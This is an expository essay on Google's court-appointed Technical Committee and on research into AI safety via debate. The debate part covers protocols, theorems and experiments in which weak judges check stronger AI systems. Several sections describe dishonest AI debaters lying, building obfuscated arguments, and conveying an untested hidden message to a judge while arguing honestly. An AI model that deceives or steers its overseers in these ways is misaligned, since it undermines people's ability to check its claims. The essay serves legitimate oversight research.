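Mehta ordered the creation of a five-member Technical Committee to help the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and the states) enforce the judgment. The members need expertise in subjects such as software engineering, information retrieval and AI, and they get access to Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. They can also demand documents from Google and investigate complaints. They recommend which rivals should qualify and how much protection users' data needs, and Google can challenge their recommendations in court.

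Each of the main parties nominated one of the first three members. The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the committee. A group of states led by Colorado chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose John Abowd, an economist at Cornell. Those three selected the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto. Mehta approved both appointments in May 2026, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

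This is a sensible compromise between letting each side hire an advocate and letting the judge pick a favourite expert. Google's nominee can notice if the other members misunderstand the company's position, but Google can't choose the whole committee. However, the plaintiffs nominated two of the three people who picked the remaining members.

### Google's money and Google's answers

Google pays all of the panel's costs, including salaries, staff and equipment. In February 2026 the two sides disagreed about how much work the members would have to do. According to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026), the plaintiffs wanted full-time members with three-year terms and pay like that of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members with one-year terms and pay closer to an expert witness's. Google argued that most of the work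 would come in the first year. Mehta asked whether annual terms would mean renegotiating pay within months, which would put the members in the awkward position of bargaining with the company they were supervising.

The members had signed their main agreements by 30 March, nearly four months after the judgment. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the committee then set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and sent Google its first invoices on 8 April. It had received the money by 28 April. Google's control is limited because the plaintiffs approve the annual budget, but the two sides were still discussing how much detail the committee must give when it asks for funds. Google could learn from a detailed request what the committee planned to investigate.

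On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the committee's questions about data security, including a request to interview a knowledgeable employee. By 4 May, despite regular reminders, Google had supplied none of the information and hadn't named the employee. It responded much faster to a 27 April demand for syndication agreements, delivering documents within four days. The agreement on source code and algorithms was also still unsigned, because Google had sent its first draft only in mid-April. The committee's members needed that agreement, among others, before they could use the committee's formal right to see the code.

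None of this proves that Google was stalling. New institutions take time, and Mehta had expected a year of preparation, which is partly why he set the judgment's term at six years. But a committee that depends on the company for money, documents and interviews can lose weeks without any open refusal that a judge could punish.

### Who may see the committee's evidence?

The biggest argument in the spring was about information from other companies. Rivals that want Google's data must describe their security and their plans to compete, and some of this information will affect what the committee recommends. Google wanted its lawyers to see everything the committee had considered. The plaintiffs offered to show them only the information that the committee had relied on for the important parts of a recommendation, without duplicates.

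In May, both sides set out good arguments in the Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Google said it couldn't properly challenge a recommendation without the underlying material, and that its time to object would start running while it was still asking for documents. The plaintiffs said rivals would stop talking to the committee if Google could read what they said. Some rivals had already asked whether Google would learn that they had contacted the committee.

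Mehta mostly agreed with the plaintiffs. He wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (29 May 2026) that broad access for Google might deter both the rivals and the committee. Google would still receive each recommendation, the reasons for it and the information behind those reasons, and could ask for more. But he declined to let Colorado and its allies withhold rivals' business plans from Google in every case. He also ruled that Google gets the further access it requests if a rival doesn't answer when asked for permission.

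This is a version of the problem with private advisers. The information that would best expose a mistake may be something the committee considered and wrongly dismissed, which Google won't automatically see. Mehta said he trusted the committee to "separate the wheat from the chaff". His trust may be reasonable, but an overseer who learns only what the experts relied on will find it harder to know when they are wrong. Google is an unusually capable critic, though, because it understands its own systems and may spot an error without reading its rivals' submissions.

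At a hearing on 23 June, Mehta said Google deserved some more information about the committee (Chris May, 2026, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*).

### Protecting the staff

By July the disputes were about the committee's staff. The judgment already protected committee members from having to testify about the case, and the members wanted the same protection for staff. In August the Department of Justice and Google proposed an order granting it in another *Joint Status Report* (2026). The order would cover testimony about the committee's work but not wilful misconduct. They were still negotiating whether and how Google would cover staff members' legal risks.

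The protection stops either side from wearing down the committee with subpoenas. It also removes a check that Rule 706 provides, since nobody can cross-examine the people who did the analysis. Google and the judge have to test the committee's conclusions using its written reasons and whatever else they can obtain.

Members and staff also can't work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards, unless the court approves. The August proposal names 11 of those competitors, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This rule makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly expert with a job. It also discourages people who might want to work at a leading AI company next year, probably including many of those who understand the technology best.

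### Supervision over several years

In April the plaintiffs and Mehta expected rivals to begin receiving data and syndication in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. The plaintiffs must give 45 days' notice first, so that Google can ask again for a pause. Both sides have appealed. In July the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google has also complained to Mehta that the plaintiffs' proposed measures go further than his judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

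It is therefore too early to say whether the committee makes Mehta's decisions more accurate. Its first months mostly show how much an expert body needs before it can examine anything. A committee that supervises a company for six years needs an office, a budget, secure computers, and rules about who sees what, whereas an expert who answers one question needs only a contract and some documents. The company also has a say in most of the committee's arrangements.

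In return, a committee can find out whether it was right. If it recommends a way to protect users' privacy and an audit later finds a leak, the members can change the safeguard, and the judge learns something about how far to trust them. Over several years, the committee can build the track record that Goldman valued and that most witnesses lack. Supervision also suits a product that keeps changing, because an expert's report on one version of a chatbot may be out of date after the next update. Google, for example, will have to periodically report changes to its search ad auctions.

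Mehta used similar reasoning when he required Qualified Competitors to renew their status every year. Google had asked for this, but the plaintiffs called annual renewal "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits. Mehta thought an audit prompted by suspicion might come only after a rival had misused the data.

The arrangement also affects who makes the first proposal. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* contrasts it with the European Union's Digital Markets Act, under which Google first decides how to comply with similar duties and, according to the article, has used that freedom to weaken them. The overseer then has to find the weakness in a system that Google knows better. If the committee and the plaintiffs write the first draft instead, Google has to explain what is wrong with it.

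The main precedent is the technical committee in the earlier Microsoft case. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) calls it instrumental in making the remedies in that case work. Microsoft had to give competitors technical documents explaining how their software could communicate with Windows. The committee's engineers tested the documents and reported errors for Microsoft to fix. The court's supervision began in 2002 and was planned to last five years, but usable documents took so long to complete that the court extended it until 2011. If the judge had instead asked a single expert in 2003 whether Microsoft was complying, the answer might have been correct, but the judge would have had nobody to check the next set of documents.

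Another court has since chosen the same approach. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that in September 2026 a federal court in Virginia ordered Google to make its advertising technology work more closely with rivals' products. The judgment also provides for a technical monitoring committee, and the court can extend the remedies, according to the lawyer Fayrouze Masmi-Dazi in Journal du Net's *Procès Google adtech* (2026). This power matters because a company gains from every month of delay if it can wait out a fixed term.

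## How can a debate let a weak judge check a far stronger party?

Google's Technical Committee can check Google's claims because its members understand search engines. For the most capable AI systems, a court may not find a neutral expert who can follow the system's reasoning, and perhaps only another AI system of similar ability could spot a mistake. Debate protocols let a judge use that second system to check the first without having to trust either.

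### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's lie pass. Developers would train the systems on many such debates, after which a system could answer questions without a debate each time.

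"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that a faster passport service would take two weeks. The judge sees only the chain of objections that the debaters think will decide the matter, not a full comparison of the two places. If the first system switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

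Lawyers must argue for their clients, but the two AI systems in a debate choose their own answers and can give the same one if they both think it is true. They can also be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched, whereas an injured user and an AI developer seldom are. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the weaker one can't refute.

The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, because every false statement gives the opponent a way to win. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test for each kind of question and judge. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that it will hold for flaws that are easy to see once pointed out, such as a missing control group, but not for subtler ones.

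### One disputed log in 20 million

Suppose a developer says that 1,200 of its 20 million chat logs contain a safety failure, and a challenger says 1,900. A judge who spent a minute on each log would need 38 years without a break to find out who is right. Instead, the judge can put the logs in a fixed order, split them in half, and make each party commit to a count for each half.

| Logs | Developer's count | Challenger's count |
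|---|---|---|
| All 20 million | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| First 10 million | 700 | 700 |
| Second 10 million | 500 | 1,200 |

The judge checks that each party's two counts add up to its total. Since the totals differ, the counts must differ for at least one half. Here they differ for the second half, so the judge sets the first aside and splits the second in two. After at most 25 halvings, the parties disagree about a single log, which the developer counts as safe and the challenger as a failure. The judge reads the log, and the party that counted it wrongly loses.

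A party whose counts are all correct can't lose, because the debate always ends at a log where the other party's count differs from its own. The judge checks at most 50 simple sums and reads one log, but each party must label all 20 million logs to know its own counts.

Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for counting prime numbers, in which one debater gives the counts and the other only points to the half that is wrong. In both procedures, the party giving the counts must commit to them. If the developer could revise its counts after learning which half the judge would pursue, it could move the missing failures to the other half. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and between them revealed four pixels to a third program that acted as the judge. The honest program won 85 percent of the time when the liar had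 to commit to a digit in advance, but only 60 percent when it didn't.

The judge learns which party was wrong about one log but not how far off that party's total was. A developer that miscounted by one loses just as surely as one that hid 700 failures. If both parties made mistakes, the winner may have won only because it was right about the last log.

### When halving fails

The parties may agree about what the last log contains but not about whether it counts as a failure. For example, the chatbot may have given a distressed user the number of a crisis line and then carried on with the conversation. The 25 halvings don't help with that question. The parties could debate the log sentence by sentence, but eventually the judge has to define failure. If the judge does so only at the end, the verdict on 20 million logs depends on an opinion about one borderline case. A party that can predict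 the judge's mistakes might also steer the debate towards a log the judge will misread.

Some claims don't divide into parts. Whether a company took reasonable care can't be settled by adding up separate findings, and a chatbot may harm someone through a pattern that builds up over months even if no single message is harmful. According to Irving and colleagues, debate works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. They want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question is too hard to settle in the time available, so that the debate ends with an admission of ignorance instead of a wrong answer.

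A challenger without the logs can't commit to any counts. The publishers suing OpenAI were in this position until the court ordered the company to hand over its sample. The judge could let such a challenger choose which half to pursue without giving counts, but if only one log has the wrong label, a challenger guessing at every step has about a 1 in 20 million chance of reaching it. The logs also have to be genuine, because a developer that deleted its failures before the debate could win every round without lying about the logs that remain.

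### What perfect debaters could prove

To find out how much debate could add in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. On its own, the program can answer only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. With one helper, it can also confirm any answer that has a short proof, as the factors of 8,051 prove that it isn't prime. With two debaters who always make the best possible statement, it can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

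A debate can work like a game of Go. Black has a winning position if Black has a move such that, whatever White replies, Black has another good move, and so on to the end. Nobody could check every line of play, but if two perfect players finish the game, a novice who can count the score will know who had the winning position. Any question in PSPACE can be turned into a game of this kind.

Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, and real debaters aren't perfect. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who never errs, and a question precise enough for a program. It also doesn't guarantee that training will produce good debaters. Two systems might both learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any, and then start lying again.

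Random processes are also hard to check through debate. A debater describing a process with thousands of random steps can choose a convenient but possible outcome at each one. No single step would look wrong, but the final result might be extremely improbable.

### An error that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to be the hardest to drop. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used a vague term and settled on its meaning later, when they knew which meaning would help. Barnes and Christiano addressed the vagueness with a form of cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust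 its answer to fit. People can't be copied, so in their debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer instead.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. A few of its steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

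A debater can build such an argument without knowing where it fails. The debater picks a sub-claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, then argues both that it is true and that the answer follows from it. The debater defends each of these two claims in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

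Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime. A dishonest one claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those statements is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If the dishonest debater kept splitting the range this way, the honest one would have to factor the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime.

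Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, since the judge could see that the honest argument is much simpler. They worried more about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and the honest arguments were long and complicated too. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. They hadn't systematically shown the false arguments to other experts, so a better physicist might find the errors faster.

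Checking a few steps at random hardly helps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 will miss the error 98 percent of the time, while an honest argument of the same length always passes. A judge who started at even odds that the argument was honest and found nothing wrong should raise that probability only to 50.5 percent.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many errors to overturn it. Much expert knowledge does not meet this condition. An expert may be justifiably confident after seeing hundreds of similar cases but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

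### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to make the prover, the party that defends the claim, write down every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which each step must be small enough for a person to judge. The challenger reads the entire argument and disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the log dispute, the developer would publish a label for each of the 20 million logs, and the challenger would dispute one label.

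This kind of debate is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. For example, a person could check an entire contract drafted by an AI system by reading a small, fixed number of its sentences.

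People disagree about many steps, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the prover, an AI system, is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75 percent of people would see a clear flaw in that study. If the challenger objects, the judge asks a group of people, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent. When the argument involves chance, the two debaters generate random numbers together so that a liar can't choose convenient outcomes.

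This version works only if small errors in the probabilities do not add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by at most about K points. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K, so the protocol saves little work when K is large. A single debate also gives a weak guarantee, since a true claim wins at least 60 percent of the time and a false one at most 40 percent. But the majority verdict of 101 debates would be right about 98 percent of the time.

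The approach assumes that the prover can write out its argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI system can become too long to write out once every step is simple enough for a person to judge. A list of labels for 20 million logs is long but feasible, but nobody knows how to write a complete argument of this kind for the claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

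A prover can also win honestly while misleading the judge about something else. The prover's estimates only have to be accurate enough, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows that it can use this leeway to convey a message of its own. In the paper's example, a prover correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which the debate did not test. An experiment that scored only the verdict would not detect that second belief.

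### Estimating instead of finding

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can explore only parts of it, which brings back the problem of hidden errors. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) addressed this by making the opponent an estimator, who has to say how likely each claim is to be true but doesn't have to find the error.

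The estimator first gives a probability that the main claim is true. The prover predicts whether this is too high or too low and splits the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. The estimator loses points if the new probabilities imply that the first one was wrong in the direction the prover predicted. The prover then picks a sub-claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover wins points if the estimate was wrong in the predicted direction.

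Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither party knows which. The estimator can give each a 75 percent chance of being true. If the prover bets that a sub-claim is more likely to be true than that, it gains a little three times out of four and loses three times as much the fourth time. Because it doesn't know which sub-claim is false, it only breaks even on average.

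Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can, on average, avoid being beaten by any dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover. But the extra computing power needed grows quickly with the number of sub-claims in each split. Their bound includes a factor of 64 for two sub-claims, about 4,100 for four and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

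An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable, for a given number ρ, if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. When a conclusion needs all of 100 steps to be right, ρ is 100, so a 1 percent chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to fail if the errors never occur together. When a conclusion needs a majority of the evidence and two-thirds supports it, ρ is only 4.

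An estimator can defeat a true but unstable argument by doubting every step a little, so the protocol rejects some claims that both debaters know are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when a developer wants to release a dangerous product. It makes less sense for an injured user, whose case may need every step in the evidence to hold. For mathematical proofs, which also depend on every step, the researchers suggest using Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and keeping debate for less exact claims.

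The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors on the corrected version, dated July 2026.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover splits the claim into sub-claims and states which are true. If the challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

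Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose the prover says 66 of 99 papers qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and checking one of the 66 at random will find a bad paper at least a quarter of the time. If the prover instead says only 50 qualify, one bad paper would overturn the claim, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let the challenger reject that argument as too sensitive.

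The measure of sensitivity is equivalent to ρ in prover-estimator debate, and the challenger has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. Over d rounds, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1 in ρ^d. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching a lying prover. If each split produced 99 sub-claims, checking every final claim would mean checking 970,299 of them. An honest prover who can answer every sub-claim never loses, so one loss is enough to reject the claim.

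This guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by playing honestly whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on how the prover plays, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

The dispute about logs shows what the sensitivity rule excludes. A claim that exactly 1,200 of 20 million logs are failures is as sensitive as possible, because one wrong label makes it false. A claim that fewer than 1 percent are failures can be much less sensitive. If the developer labels 20,000 logs as failures, the claim is false only if at least 180,000 of the other logs are failures too. In that case, a judge who read about 330 of the other logs at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding a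 failure. But many safety claims are sensitive. A single log can refute the claim that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon, and random sampling probably won't find that log.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Such a protocol can ask people for judgments but can't use any knowledge of how they reach them. Their own guarantee assumes that those judgments are correct and that everyone accepts the rule linking the sub-claims to the main claim before the debate starts. In their example, the judge must already agree that a majority of published papers settles the matter. If journals had published only the favourable studies, a debate that followed every rule could still confirm a false claim.

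### How little can the judge read?

When the debaters are all-powerful, the judge can have very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work as the number of bits (binary digits) the judge must read. In its basic protocol, one debater writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation. The other names one step as wrong, and the judge reads that step's number, its result and the two inputs it used. For a calculation with a billion steps, the judge reads at most 33 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more.

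They also proved that if an answer depends on every bit of a question a million bits long, the judge must read at least 20 bits, because fewer would not be enough to single out one position among a million. For every question that an efficient debate can decide, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Letting the judge read at random makes little difference.

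These numbers are a poor measure of a person's time. The step's number takes only a few bits, but if the step is a chat log, the judge may need ten minutes to read it and an hour to decide whether it was a failure. The result also assumes that the debaters can find any error, however well hidden. For debaters with realistic limits, the protocol of Li and colleagues may need hundreds of debates, each judged by a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models come close to the theoretical minimum.

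### Checking one party without an opponent

A judge may have access to only one informed party. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. For precisely defined calculations, these proofs also let the checker verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, without an opponent. But they depend on the exact instructions of the calculation, and nobody can write such instructions for human judgment. This is one reason researchers turned to competing debaters.

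Interactive proofs can still work in special cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives methods for calculations whose result stays the same even if a few human answers are wrong, which a designer might arrange by asking several people and taking the majority. It also covers answers that follow a strict algebraic pattern, though human judgments are unlikely to. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes the approach more efficient by letting the checker return an AI prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something else. The prover can't tailor its second answer to its first because it has no memory of the first.

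*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an approach closer to what an ordinary reviewer could do. The reviewer asks a language model for details of its argument and checks them. Only passed checks count as evidence, not the model's explanations alone. The reviewer accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

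A check counts only if the reviewer knows it has at least a certain chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. Zhang and colleagues proved that, by running enough of these checks, the reviewer can keep the risk of accepting a false claim below any chosen level, even if some checks contain mistakes. But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake.

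Suppose a true claim passes each check 98 percent of the time. If each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, five checks cut the risk of accepting one to about 3 percent or less, and a true claim passes all five 90 percent of the time. If each check exposes a false claim only one time in ten, the reviewer needs 29 checks to bring the risk below 5 percent, and a true claim passes all 29 only 56 percent of the time.

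Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule against randomly chosen requirements for speakers and rooms. If there are 1,000 requirements and the schedule violates only one, the organiser must check 950 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding the violation. Small checks are easier than a full review, but they save little work when a single error makes the claim false.

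Simulations on two sets of very hard exam questions used a second language model as the reviewer. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some combinations of task and model pair, but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how reliably a human reviewer would carry out the checks.

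## Do judges decide more accurately after a debate?

The theorems about debate assume ideal debaters and judges who rarely make mistakes. To test whether debate helps ordinary judges, researchers stage debates on questions whose answers they already know and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They usually compare the result with how often judges are right after consultancy, in which a single informed party argues for one answer that may be wrong, and sometimes with how often judges are right without help.

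Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of the first such studies in 2022. People argued in writing over hard reading-comprehension questions, for one turn in the first study and two in the second. Neither study found a significant improvement in the judges' accuracy.

### A story the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges decided more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert. The questions were about science-fiction stories, each roughly 28,000 characters long, which the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Each debater argued for one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In consultancy, the expert argued for an answer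 assigned at random, so about half of the consultants had to defend a false one.

Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. Lying consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, which an opponent who had read the story could have quoted.

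Judges also stated how likely they thought each answer was. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said "50 percent" and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so by this measure they would have done better to say "50 percent" without listening to the consultant. Confident mistakes can pull the average below −1 even when judges are right 74 percent of the time, as they were after consultancies. A judge who is right that often but always 95 percent sure scores about −1.18 before the penalty.

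The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues restored it with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
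|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These gains are large, but the judges mainly lacked access to the stories, which they could have understood if they had been allowed to read them. Debate worked roughly like discovery in a court case, except that each side already knew where the useful passages were. The gains also depended on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify quotes, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

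### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, using language models as both debaters and judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, come closer to testing a gap in understanding alone, because the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

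When the article was hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge model were again more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or with no help. But every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself. This suggests that a court would decide more accurately by reading a chat log, if it is short enough, than by hearing two lawyers quote from it.

When no information was hidden from the judges, they were still more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, but barely more accurate than when they answered alone. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 became somewhat more accurate after a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5 both did worse than when they answered alone. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger debater to learn from.

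This fits the research on mock jurors, who recognised flaws that were easy to see once pointed out but not subtler ones. A judge can easily use a quotation from a hidden story once a debater points it out, but often can't do the same with a disputed step in a physics problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers train models to answer questions directly but seldom to judge arguments. If so, practice at judging might help.

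### What should debate have to beat?

Debate has beaten consultancy much more consistently than it has beaten the unaided judge, so it matters whether consultancy is a fair comparison. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give convincing answers rather than true ones.

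A consultant who must defend a false answer half the time is much less reliable than most real advisers, and a judge who deferred to one would do no better than chance. Kenton and colleagues accept that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

Assigned answers resemble the positions taken in some real disputes. A company defending a lawsuit will argue that its product was safe whether or not it was, so the judge learns nothing from its position. The even split between right and wrong answers is still artificial, because nobody knows how often such companies are right. But when an AI system chooses its own answer, that choice is evidence, and assigning the answer removes that evidence.

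Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen, with open debate, in which one debater does the same and an opponent must argue for the other answer. Judges followed the open consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

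Whether debate or consultancy is more accurate overall depends on how often the informed party is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of an open consultant's answers, whether true or false. In open debate, the same judge accepts 80 percent of the true answers and rejects half of the false ones. If the informed party is right 90 percent of the time, the judge's accuracy is 82 percent with consultancy and 77 percent with debate. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, the figures are 58 and 68 percent. With these numbers, debate is more accurate whenever the informed party is right less than 80 percent of the time. Even above that point, the judge rejects five times as many false answers with debate, which matters more than overall accuracy if accepting a false answer means releasing a dangerous product.

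### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both sides choose their positions. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model then read the arguments and judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

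The judges' scores are macro-F1 scores, which penalise a judge for approving everything. The F1 score for right solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of solutions the judge called right that were right and the share of right solutions that the judge recognised. It is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding score for wrong solutions. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all 100 is 60 percent accurate but gets an F1 of 0.75 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.375.

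The May 2026 paper covered five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. A June update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added three on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight. "Answer alone" means the judge saw only the solution, and "one critique" means the debate ended after the critic's first comment. The last column shows the change in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to full debate, in percentage points.

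| Task, strong model / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
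| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

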